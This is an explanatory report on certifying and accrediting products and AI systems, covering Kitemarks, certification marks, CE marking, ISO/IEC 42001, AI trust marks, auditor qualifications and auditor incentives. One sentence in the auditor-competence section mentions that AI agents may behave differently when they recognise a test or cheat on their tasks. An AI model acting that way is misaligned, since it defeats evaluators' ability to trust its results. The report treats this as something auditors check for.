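2. BSI tests a sample that represents normal production against the product standard for smoke alarms.
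3. If the results are satisfactory, BSI grants a one-year licence and lists the maker, the standard and the certified models in a public register.
4. BSI keeps checking. It can visit the factory, ask for more samples, or buy alarms on the open market at the maker's expense.

BSI's *Smoke alarms a guide to product testing and certification* explains that during factory visits, where possible, BSI takes a sample from stock or the end of the production line and tests it again. The maker must also tell BSI about any complaint that the alarms don't meet the standard, and must notify BSI before changing the product.

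If the maker breaks the terms, BSI can suspend the licence until the problem is fixed. During the suspension, the maker must stop using the mark on the affected product and take any non-compliant alarms off the market. If the maker can't or won't fix the breach, BSI can narrow or withdraw the licence. It can also make the maker publish a warning if the public may be in danger.

Repeat tests make sense for alarms because a factory can make good ones in March and bad ones in June, for instance if a supplier changes a sensor. Copies of the same software are identical, so the equivalent check for the X-ray firm is to test version 3.3 rather than a second copy of version 3.2.

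### Certification marks in trade mark law

A certification mark shows that the mark's owner has certified some characteristic of a product, such as its material, quality or accuracy, whereas an ordinary trade mark shows which company the product comes from. CITMA's *What is a certification trade mark?* gives film age ratings and the Red Tractor logo on British food as examples.

To register a certification mark in the UK, the owner must file rules for its use. Trade Marks Registry's *Certification and collective marks* (2019) lists what they have to cover:

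- who may use the mark
- which characteristics the mark certifies
- how the owner tests those characteristics and supervises use of the mark
- any fees
- how to resolve disputes, with an independent person or body having the final say.

The registry must approve the rules and be satisfied that the owner is competent to certify the goods or services. Anyone can inspect the rules, and amendments take effect only once the registry approves them.

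The mark itself must suggest that a certification scheme exists. The registry would reject "Guaranteed 100% cotton" for shirts, because any shirt maker might use those words, but it would accept "Cottonmark 100% cotton". By the same reasoning, it would probably reject "Trustworthy AI" as a certification mark for chatbots.

The owner also can't run a business that supplies the kind of goods or services it certifies, so a company that sells chatbots can't own a certification mark for chatbots. The registry doesn't investigate the applicant's business. It asks for a statement and leaves others to challenge a false one. The registry can revoke a mark if the owner starts trading in the certified goods, fails to enforce the rules or lets the mark become misleading.

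*Kitemark held partially invalid* (Popple, 2018) describes the Kitemark's unusual legal history. BSI once held more than 50 certification mark registrations for it, but gave them all up and in 2012 applied to register the Kitemark as an ordinary trade mark, partly to escape the bar on trading. Omega Flex challenged the registration. The company alleged that BSI had let a competitor use the Kitemark on products that didn't meet the standard.

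In November 2018 a hearing officer at the UK's Intellectual Property Office (2018) held that the Kitemark's registration was invalid except for standards development, certification and related services. Because the public saw the Kitemark as a sign of quality, using it as an ordinary brand on goods that didn't meet the standards could deceive people.

UK law doesn't require the owner of a quality mark to register it as a certification mark, so a seal on an AI product may have no approved, public rules. A buyer can check the trade marks register and, if the seal isn't listed there as a certification mark, ask the owner for the rules.

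### Types of product certification

ISO/IEC 17067 describes several types of scheme for certifying products. They differ mainly in what the certifier does after the first test.

| Type | What the certifier checks first | What it checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Samples of the product | Nothing |
| 1b | A particular batch | Nothing, and the certificate covers only that batch |
| 2 | Samples of the product | Samples from the market |
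| 3 | Samples of the product | Samples from the factory, and the production process |
| 4 | Samples of the product | Samples from the factory, the market or both, and the production process |
| 5 | Samples, and the production process or management system | Samples from the factory, the market or both, and the production process, the management system or both |
| 6 | A service or process | The service or process, and the management system behind it |

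The Kitemark for smoke alarms is closest to type 5. A single test of the X-ray software would be type 1a, and the certificate would be out of date as soon as the firm released version 3.3. For software that changes every few weeks, something like type 5 is better. The certifier would test one version, audit the firm's release process, and later test other versions that it chooses.

A body that certifies products should meet ISO/IEC 17065, which covers its competence, impartiality and procedures. UKAS has accredited one such body, BTTG, to certify protective equipment under UK law (BTTG, *Publicly available information for ISO/IEC 17065 UKCA product conformity certification*, 2024). BTTG's services include examining a product type, supervising product checks at random intervals and assessing quality assurance in production.

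ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of management systems, so accreditation to that standard doesn't show that a body is competent to certify products. A buyer who sees a product mark should look for accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065.

### How CE marking differs

CE marking is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the EU laws that require the marking. For most products, the manufacturer makes this declaration without any outside check. The marking is compulsory where those laws apply, so it shows only that the manufacturer claims to have met the legal minimum. The Kitemark is generally voluntary, and BSI has to assess a product before it can carry the mark.

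The AI Act requires CE marking for high-risk systems. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, will be able to add the marking after doing its own assessment. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number must follow the marking, so a buyer can tell whether an outsider was involved. Software can carry the marking in digital form, for example on a screen that users can easily reach.

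The rules for recruitment tools and the other uses listed in Annex III don't apply until December 2027. Until then, a CE marking on a device that contains AI usually concerns other laws, such as those on electrical safety or radio equipment.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't a product label

ISO/IEC 42006 requires every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to include a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. This requirement also appears in NABCB's checklist. The general rules for certifying management systems also prohibit clients from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or using it in any other way that suggests the product conforms to a standard.

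The client may include a sentence about its certificate on packaging or in accompanying information. The sentence must identify the company, the type of management system, the standard and the certification body, and must not imply that the product is certified. The rules define packaging as anything that can be removed without damaging the product.

This definition is hard to apply to software, which often has no packaging. A logo on the X-ray software's login screen is probably part of the product, so the firm shouldn't put one there. It could write on its website, "Our AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001", and name the certifier, but it couldn't advertise "ISO/IEC 42001-certified detection of collapsed lungs".

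Certification bodies can add stricter rules. BSI (2021) doesn't let clients put its "Certified" logo on a product's packaging, use it for activities outside the certificate's scope or share it with other companies in the same group. BSI also suggests wording, such as "ISO 9001 certified by BSI under certificate number FM123456". It tells clients to make clear that the certificate is for the management system, but the suggested wording leaves that out, so clients should add it.

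Certification bodies are responsible for enforcing these rules. If a client misuses a mark, the body can ask for a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the misuse or take legal action.

### Reading a company announcement

In July 2026 Suprema, a South Korean company that makes fingerprint and face scanners for doors, announced that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, reported that the certificate covers the AI used in the company's BioStation and BioEntry series and its BioStar platform.

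As Lagonsin's article makes clear, Suprema's certification covers its management system, not the BioStation scanners. The auditors examined the company's policies, responsibilities, risk controls and oversight. The product names show which AI work the system covers.

Suprema's chief executive, Hanchul Kim, said that buyers want assurance that the AI in these products is accurate and that it is "governed responsibly". The certificate supports only the second claim, so a building manager who wants to know how often a scanner admits the wrong person needs test results.

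Lagonsin's article describes the certifier only as an accredited third party. A buyer should ask Suprema for the certifier's name and the certificate number before relying on the certificate.

### Marks for AI systems in 2026

In September 2026, BSI's list of AI services, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, didn't include a Kitemark for AI. AI appears on BSI's timeline of the Kitemark only in an imagined entry for 2029.

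BSI offers an assessment called AI Performance, in which assessors test a model's performance, robustness and fairness. A company that completes it may use the BSI Mark of Trust, which BSI describes as one of its "Kitemark equivalent" marks. BSI's *About AI Performance* lists the types of model covered, including classifiers, object detection systems and biometric systems. BSI offers a separate assessment for language models that a company has adapted.

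According to BSI's *AI Performance*, assessors check whether a system meets its manufacturer's claims. They use metrics from international standards, but the manufacturer decides what to claim, so even software that makes many errors could earn the mark. Three of the six documents BSI lists for the tests are technical reports, which contain no requirements. Buyers should therefore ask to see the verified claim and its figures.

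Corsight, which makes facial recognition software, received the mark in February 2026. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* reports that BSI tested the software on controlled datasets, checked it for bias and examined how well it handled poor-quality data. The article doesn't give error rates, which a police force considering the software would need, broken down by group and image quality.

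Other organisations also certify or evaluate AI systems:

- **AIUC-1** is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that combines certification with insurance. BSI offers the certification, which involves auditing and testing an agent's safety, security, reliability and operational controls.
- **IEEE CertifAIEd**, from the engineering association IEEE, assesses systems against ethical criteria that cover transparency, accountability, privacy and bias.
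- **The Nemko AI Trust Mark** is for products with AI built in. Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, describes it in Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* as confirmation that a product complies with regulations, ethical practices and industry best practices. This is a very broad claim, so a buyer should ask which regulations and which criteria Nemko checked.
- **MISSION AI** is a standard that the German organisation VDE uses to evaluate AI systems. The evaluation begins with a description of the intended use and an analysis of the harm a failure could cause, which determines what the assessors examine most closely.

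These schemes assess different things, so a buyer can't rank two products by their marks. A product with a verified error rate of 5% and no ethics assessment isn't, in general, better or worse than one with an ethics assessment and no verified error rate.

### When the model changes

An update to a model doesn't normally invalidate an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the certificate covers the organisation. An update is more likely to invalidate a product's mark. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) notes that the more detailed a certificate is, the sooner it may have to expire. For example, a statement that version 3.2 finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs does not cover version 3.3.

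Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system, even if only existing customers will use the new version. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes the intended purpose.

For systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

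Suppose a company sells software that detects callers' emotions from their voices. The company documents a plan to retrain the model every month on new English-language calls and to release each new version only if its error rate on a fixed test set stays below 10% for every group of speakers.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The company redesigns a menu without affecting how people use the results | No new assessment, because the change doesn't affect compliance |
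| A monthly retrained version passes the test | No new assessment, because the documentation covers the change |
| A retrained version has a 12% error rate for one group | The plan doesn't allow the company to release it |
| The company replaces the model with another developer's | Probably a new assessment, because the evidence on accuracy concerns the old model |
| The company sells the software to insurers for spotting dishonest claims | A new assessment, because the purpose has changed |

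The plan has to be specific, because almost any update would count as planned if a provider could write "we may retrain the model to improve it". An assessor should require limits on the data, the type of change and the test results, and check that the provider can restore the previous version if an update goes wrong.

If a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must tell that body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider decides whether its own modification is substantial, and it has an incentive to conclude that it isn't. Anyone else who makes a substantial modification, such as a customer, takes on the provider's legal duties.

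Certificates under the AI Act also expire, after at most four years for systems listed in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body must reassess the system before renewing its certificate. Four years is a long time for AI because, even if the provider never changes the system, its users and their data can change, and attackers may discover new weaknesses.

A new edition of a standard can also end a certificate early. Intertek, a testing company, issues product licences for up to five years but shortens them if a newer standard replaces the one it tested against.

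### Suspension, reduction of scope and withdrawal

A certification body suspends a certificate when it has serious reason to doubt it but expects the client can fix the problem. LRQA's *Suspension and withdrawal of approval* lists grounds such as failing to maintain the management system, refusing to let auditors check it, and not paying bills. A suspended client can't advertise its certificate or accept orders that require one, and it must notify existing customers whose contracts require it.

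If the problem affects only part of what the certificate covers, the certification body can remove that part from the certificate's scope. Suppose the X-ray firm keeps good records for its adult software but not for a new children's version. The certification body could remove only the children's version. The firm would then have to change any advertisement that implied the certificate still covered both.

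Withdrawal ends the certificate, usually because the client has failed to fix the cause of a suspension, though a client can also request it. BASEC, which certifies cables, gives clients 60 days to fix a failure, according to its *Suspension, Reinstatement, Withdrawal, Cancellation of Certificate(s)* (2026). If the client succeeds, BASEC lifts the suspension and publishes a notice on its website for at least 90 days. If not, the scheme manager decides whether to withdraw the certificate.

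Under the AI Act, if a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

Outsiders may find it hard to discover that a certificate has been suspended. BSI's *Policy certification* (2016) says BSI will publish suspensions in its client directory, but a drafting comment left in the published document suggests deleting this commitment because the directory shows only active certificates. If a directory works that way, people searching it can't tell a suspended certificate from one that expired or never existed.

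### What buyers understand

BSI reports that 67% of UK consumers recognise the Kitemark and that 70% have more confidence in products that carry it. BSI has a commercial interest in these figures, and they don't measure whether consumers understand what the mark certifies, such as which impacts BSI tested on a bicycle helmet.

In 2023, CDEI interviewed experts from fields such as cybersecurity, medical devices and sustainability, and concluded that some sustainability labels had failed because users didn't recognise them. AI marks could easily have the same problem, because there are several of them and they are newer than the Kitemark.

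Even specialists confuse certification with accreditation, which is what a certification body receives. Biometric Update, for example, referred to Corsight's ISO/IEC 42001 certification as "accreditation". Most buyers probably don't know the difference. A useful study would show people a mark on an AI product, ask them what they think was checked, and compare their answers with the scheme's rules.

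### How to check a mark

A buyer can check most marks in a few minutes:

1. **Get the details.** Ask for the certificate, which should show the company's legal name, the standard and its edition, the scope, the dates, the certifier and a unique number.
2. **Search the certifier's register.** Find the certifier's website independently instead of following a link from the seller. BSI has separate directories for Kitemark products and certified management systems, so search the one that matches the claim.
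3. **Compare the scope with what you are buying.** A certificate that BSI issued to the UK's Intellectual Property Office, BSI's *Trade Mark ISO 9001 Quality Certificate* (2016), covered trade mark applications from payment of the fee up to registration. It didn't cover patents, or disputes over marks already on the register, such as the one about BSI's own Kitemark.
4. **Check the version.** For a mark on an AI system, ask which version the certifier tested and what has changed since. For ISO/IEC 42001, ask for the statement of applicability named on the certificate.
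5. **Check the accreditation.** Look up the certifier on the accreditation body's website and make sure its accreditation covers the standard in question. BM TRADA's *Certificate of Registration* (2020), for example, directs readers to BM TRADA to verify the certificate and to UKAS to see which of BM TRADA's activities are accredited.
6. **For a CE marking, ask for the EU declaration of conformity.** If a notified body's number follows the letters, look the body up in the NANDO database and check that it may assess that type of product.
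7. **If the certificate isn't in the register, ask the certifier.** The rules for management system certification require certification bodies to disclose a certificate's status on request, although they can limit access in exceptional cases, for example for security reasons. The seller may have mistyped the number, or the certifier may have suspended the certificate last week.

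## Why testers are accredited and how it is done

A hospital that can't judge an AI system usually can't judge the system's auditor either. It could hire a second auditor to check the first, but then it would have to judge the second. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, raised this problem in May 2026 when announcing a scheme to approve AI testers. Teo wants companies to have their systems tested but, according to The Edge Singapore, said they naturally ask, "who can I trust as a tester?"

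The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024 and said the quality of their services was unclear. It cited a World Privacy Forum report that suggested up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

Accreditation spares each buyer the work of judging testers. An accreditation body employs people who know how certifiers and laboratories should work, and they examine each one for everyone who will rely on it. A hospital buying an AI system then has to trust only one national body, such as UKAS, instead of investigating every tester itself.

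### How an accreditation body examines a certifier

When a certification body wants to start certifying AI management systems, the accreditation body first reviews its documents. NABCB's form for this review has a row for each clause of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. The certifier enters the part of its manual that deals with the clause, and the assessor marks it as compliant or not and adds comments. The form has space for two rounds of responses, so the certifier can fix gaps. One row is for liability insurance or an equivalent, which must provide cover in proportion to the clients' revenue.

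Next, the assessors compare auditors' personnel records with the certifier's competence criteria for each job. They also check how the certifier found out whether its auditors can apply what they know. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a competent evaluator to watch each new auditor conduct an audit.

The assessors then watch a real audit, such as the certifier's audit of the X-ray firm, without taking part. The auditor might check whether changes were approved by sampling only from the folder of completed approvals, where an unapproved change can't appear. Nobody could discover that habit by reading the certifier's manual. The assessor would record a nonconformity against the certifier, not the X-ray firm.

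If the certifier passes, the accreditation body grants accreditation for a limited scope and publishes the details in a schedule. ISO/IEC 17011 then requires the body to visit the certifier at least every two years and fully reassess it at least every five.

Watching audits is a weak check because assessors see so few of them. If a certifier carries out 200 AI audits a year, 20 of them badly, and an assessor watches two at random, there is an 81% chance that both are good. Auditors probably take more care when someone is watching, which weakens the check further. Assessors therefore also read the files of finished audits, and they should choose those files themselves.

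### Which standard applies to which tester

| Tester | Standard it must meet | Example of its work in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier of management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Certifying a developer to ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Certifier of products | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying version 3.2 of the X-ray software |
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measuring a classifier's error rates |
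| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examining a robot's design against safety requirements |
| Certifier of persons | ISO/IEC 17024 | Examining people who want to become lead auditors |
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Assessing any of the testers above |

An organisation accredited for one kind of work may also sell other kinds. In October 2026 BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). BSI's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 covers the certification of management systems, so a buyer of one of the new services should ask whether BSI is accredited for that service too.

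*Testing Laboratories*, by South Korea's accreditation body KOLAS, explains that customers receive accredited reports for tests within a laboratory's accredited scope. A laboratory accredited to test image classifiers may also test chatbots, but it can't present the chatbot results as accredited. Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act need a separate designation from a member state, even if they are accredited.

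### Who checks the accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies check one another. To join the international arrangement, a national body generally has to pass an evaluation within a recognised regional group, such as the Inter American Accreditation Cooperation (IAAC). The group repeats the evaluation every four years, according to IAAC's *International recognition*. The evaluators come from other accreditation bodies, and no higher authority oversees these bodies. Members have a reason to be strict, because one careless member makes everyone's accreditations look less reliable. But they may hesitate to exclude a country's only accreditation body.

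Members of the arrangement agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own, which is called mutual recognition. If a Korean laboratory with the right accreditation has measured a system's error rates, a British customer shouldn't need to pay to have the test repeated.

Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran an arrangement for laboratories and inspection, and the IAF ran a separate one for certifiers (IAAC, *International and Regional Accreditation Cooperations*). On 1 January 2026, a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over from both (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations*, 2026). Its single arrangement will cover everything the two old ones did, according to *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated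 matters* (2026) by NATA, an Australian accreditation body and founding member of Global ACI.

The merger changes little for buyers. UKAS told its customers that existing accreditations would still be recognised and that they should keep using the ILAC and IAF marks until the new one was available, so an old mark on a 2026 certificate is no reason for suspicion.

Mutual recognition binds accreditation bodies, but buyers can still prefer one body to another. BSI already had accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from UKAS and the Dutch body RvA when it obtained a third from the American body ANAB in March 2026. BSI (2026) said this would give the US market confidence in its certificates. The third accreditation would have added nothing if American customers treated all three bodies as equivalent.

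A certifier can also advertise accreditation from an organisation that doesn't belong to the arrangement. A buyer who doesn't recognise the accreditation body's name should check that it is a member and that its membership covers the type of work in question.

### What an AI auditor has to know

ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum requirements for anyone who audits AI management systems. Each auditor needs:

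- a university education or equivalent professional training
- four or more years in a full-time IT or data protection job, and a year or more of work related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three complete audits, within the last five years and under a more experienced auditor
- continuing training to stay up to date.

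The earlier audits can be of any management system, such as quality management under ISO 9001, and don't have to involve AI. It is also unclear from the standard whether the year related to AI can be one of the four. If it can, someone could qualify with three years of running a company's email servers, one year of work on sales forecasts, three days of training and two weeks of quality audits.

The standard lets an audit team share some of the required expertise among its members. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, notes that the necessary skills "are not naturally present in one person". Each auditor must know basic AI concepts and the client's line of business. The team as a whole must understand methods such as machine learning, know about bias and data quality, and be familiar with all 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC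 42001. It also needs expertise in the client's technical area, which for the X-ray firm is image recognition in healthcare.

People who review audit reports must meet the same requirements as the auditors. If someone else makes the final decision to certify, that person doesn't need experience with AI.

**Team leaders** need more experience. They must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management system audits, normally ISO/IEC 42001 audits under an experienced AI auditor. Hardly anyone had taken part in three such audits at first, so the standard lets team leaders count three ISO/IEC 27001 information security audits instead. This exception lasts until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, so the leader of an AI audit may have no previous experience of auditing AI.

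Security auditors can use much of their experience when they audit AI systems, because they know how to sample records, question engineers and trace an incident to its cause. They would find unapproved model changes at the X-ray firm as easily as an AI specialist would.

An auditor without the right expertise might miss flaws in a test report. Suppose the software must be shown, with 95% confidence, to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs. An auditor who doesn't know statistics would probably accept 95 found out of 100, although the software has to find 96. The auditor might also not ask whether X-rays of the same patients appeared in both the training data and the test data, an overlap that would make the software look better than it is.

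Auditing the developer of an AI agent is harder still, and a year of work on sales forecasts in 2019 would not have prepared an auditor for it. The auditor should ask if the developer has checked whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test and whether it can cheat on its tasks.

The minimum requirements for auditors are probably enough for checking that a company follows its own procedures, but they are too low for judging whether those procedures would catch the most serious failures of a modern model. A certifier can add a technical expert to the audit team, and an accreditation body can insist on it, since the team has to cover the client's technical area. A buyer can ask the certifier what experience its audit team had with the type of model the client develops.

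### How UKAS began accrediting AI certifiers

After ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, UKAS invited certification bodies to join a pilot. It had six applications by July 2024 (BMTA, *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation*, 2024) and eight by the end of the application period (UKAS, *Pilot accreditation update*). UKAS was still working out what its own assessors needed to know. It began without ISO/IEC 42006, which contains rules on auditors' competence, because that standard didn't come out until 2025.

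UKAS set up a technical advisory committee and hired specialists under contract. In September 2025 it reported that its assessors were watching audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers, including BSI, LRQA, Intertek and Schellman, were close to finishing, and another 12 were in a second group.

BSI received the first UKAS accreditation for this work in November 2025, about 16 months after those first six applications. Other accreditation bodies had been faster. Intertek (2025) announced in July 2025 that JAS-ANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, had accredited it to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 worldwide.

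More UKAS accreditations followed. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported one for the British certifier ISOQAR in March 2026, and LRQA has also announced one. UKAS has now ended the pilot, and its ordinary operations team handles new applications. Its website lists the accredited certifiers. Taking part in the pilot did not amount to accreditation, so a buyer should check that the certifier is on that list.

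On 18 August 2026 UKAS extended its work from organisations to individuals by accrediting PECB under ISO/IEC 17024 to certify lead implementers, who set up AI management systems, and lead auditors, who check them. PECB (2026) described itself as the first body with UKAS accreditation to certify people "implementing and auditing AI systems". That overstates what the certificates cover, because both schemes concern ISO/IEC 42001, which is a standard for management systems.

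An auditor's PECB certificate could help a certification body meet ISO/IEC 42006, which calls for recognised qualifications in AI management systems. The certificate doesn't replace the years of work or the supervised audits.

### The UK's plan for a profession

In its roadmap of September 2025, the UK government compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance.

| Option | What someone would assess | Main obstacle in 2025 |
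|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and knowledge | No agreement on which skills the work requires, and little suitable training |
| Process certification | A method, such as a firm's procedure for bias audits | Cost, delay and methods that are still changing |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | Few standards for accredited firms to certify against |

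The government put professional certification first and judged the market too immature for the other two to bring their full benefits. It suggested starting with auditors, because auditing is more developed than other kinds of AI assurance. Its model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a common standard of competence for cybersecurity workers.

It gives several objections to certifying processes. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms stay away because of the cost. A firm with a certified method may also be slow to improve it. Certifying one method could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't.

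The government mentioned certification against ISO/IEC 24027, a technical report on measuring bias, as an example of what might work later. ISO and IEC would first have to add requirements to the report.

The weakness of certifying individual auditors first is that a skilled auditor can still do a bad audit if their employer allows two days for work that needs ten. Accrediting the firm can address this, because the assessors examine how the firm plans its audits. On the other hand, an auditor who answers to a professional body has a stronger reason to refuse to sign off on a bad audit.

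Practitioners disagree about how such certificates should work. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts. The interviewees broadly agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but not on how much of each, or on who should grant certification. Groves and colleagues concluded that certification and accreditation are "not a silver bullet". They recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, because examining financial models requires different knowledge from examining social media.

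A government-backed consortium now has to settle these questions. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, leads it, and the members include UKAS, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which specialises in measurement. The consortium started in June 2026 for an initial year (BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*).

Besides the code of ethics, the skills framework and the list of information that clients should provide, the consortium must give the government recommendations on data standards and on how the profession should develop. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says that a professional register is a likely way for practitioners to show that they follow the code. A register would be most useful if the public could search it and BCS could strike people off. The consortium also has to consider whether practitioners should be certified,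 registered or both.

Its work is at an early stage. Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, told a conference in September 2026 that people still use the term "assurance" in slightly different ways and that career routes are still developing. Logan also reported that four in five BCS members surveyed wanted recognised training or certification in AI ethics (O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*).

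*AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 30 November 2026) described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway". NPL had opened a Centre for AI Measurement, and the consortium was still working on the profession. It has until about June 2027 to deliver its first-year work.

### Laboratories with accreditation to test AI

A few laboratories are accredited to test AI models, but only for narrow kinds of test. A research institute at Dong-Eui University in South Korea added ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers measuring the performance of classifiers, to its accredited scope in 2024 (Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*). The institute could use the document to measure how many collapsed lungs the X-ray software finds, but not to decide whether that number is high enough, because the document sets no minimum.

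BixeLab, a biometrics laboratory, obtained American accreditation in 2025 to test under ISO/IEC 19795-10, which covers how the performance of biometric systems varies between groups of people. According to Biometric Update's *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing*, the accreditation was due to expire that June unless BixeLab renewed it. A buyer should therefore check an accreditation's date as well as its scope.

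The chipmaker NVIDIA has its own accredited inspection body, the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. In June 2025, ANAB widened the lab's scope to include standards for industrial, robotic and agricultural technology (ANAB, 2025). ISO/IEC 17020 allows a company to run its own inspection body, so an inspector accredited under it isn't always an outsider.

No laboratory appears to be accredited for formally verifying neural networks under ISO/IEC 24029, though nothing in principle rules it out. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to monitor the quality of their results, and they often do this through proficiency tests, in which several laboratories examine the same item and compare their answers. The organisers of a proficiency test for formal verification could send out neural networks with planted counterexamples, like those in the verification competition's SoundnessBench set, and fail any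 laboratory that reports one of them as verified.

The assessors would also have to check that the laboratory can turn a client's requirement into a correct specification.

### Weak methods, small firms and slow standards

Accreditation shows that a tester can apply a method competently, but it can't make a weak method valid. A laboratory that uses a published standard method generally has to show only that it can carry out the method properly. Suppose the standard method for measuring bias in hiring software is to pool the results for every job and calculate one ratio. An accredited laboratory testing pymetrics would correctly report the reassuring pooled ratio and miss the adverse impact in individual positions. Ten accredited laboratories would all miss it, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable.

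Small firms also pay more for accreditation relative to their size. A certifier with five employees must meet the same requirements as BSI. If it sends both of its qualified auditors to a client, it needs a third qualified person to review their report. It can hire individual auditors and experts under contract, but under ISO/IEC 42006 it cannot outsource the audit to another company. Large certifiers can spread these costs over hundreds of clients, and some can afford accreditation from three countries.

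New methods take years to reach accredited testers because someone has to write a standard first. The general standard for testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, took five years and came out in November 2025, as Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'* reported. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. If that also takes five years, it will be published in about 2031. Accreditation bodies would then have to train assessors and run a pilot before the first laboratory could qualify.

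The best testers of the newest models may have no accreditation for that work because none exists yet. A buyer who insists on accreditation could end up with a less capable tester accredited for something else. For new kinds of test, it makes more sense to ask for the tester's past reports and have an expert read them.

Singapore's scheme is an attempt to move faster. It accredits firms that companies hire to find weaknesses in their AI products before release (EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). The AI Verify Foundation, which runs the scheme, planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026. Accreditation is free and lasts only 12 months, and firms that renew must meet any updated requirements (AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*).

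The short term suits a field that changes this quickly, and the lack of fees helps small firms, though applying still takes staff time. But the foundation is not Singapore's national accreditation body, so buyers in other countries can't assume that mutual recognition covers the firms it approves.

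## Who pays the auditor and how certificates come to mislead

Even a competent, accredited certifier has a reason to be lenient, because the company it audits chooses it, pays it and can replace it. Suppose the X-ray firm pays its certifier £12,000 a year. The certifier may lose the next contract to a rival if it reports a major nonconformity, and probably nobody will find out if it lets the problem pass.

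The auditor can produce a misleading certificate without lying. They can check 20 model changes instead of 55, grade a serious failure as minor, or accept the first explanation an engineer offers. Each of these looks like ordinary judgement, so someone reviewing the file can't easily spot it.

A clause in ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats clients' payments as a potential threat to impartiality. Guidance on that clause from ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, discusses certifiers that have few clients or only one important one, and so would be hurt most by losing a client.

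Certifiers also have a reason to be strict, since buyers will start to ignore certificates that turn out to be worthless. Evidence from other markets suggests that this incentive isn't enough. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

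### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the client loses control of the auditor. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. For most of these audits, the plant hired a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollution in the air and waste water.

The regulator had safeguards against bad audits. It recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. It could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

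In 2009 the researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the old system. For the other, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
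- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

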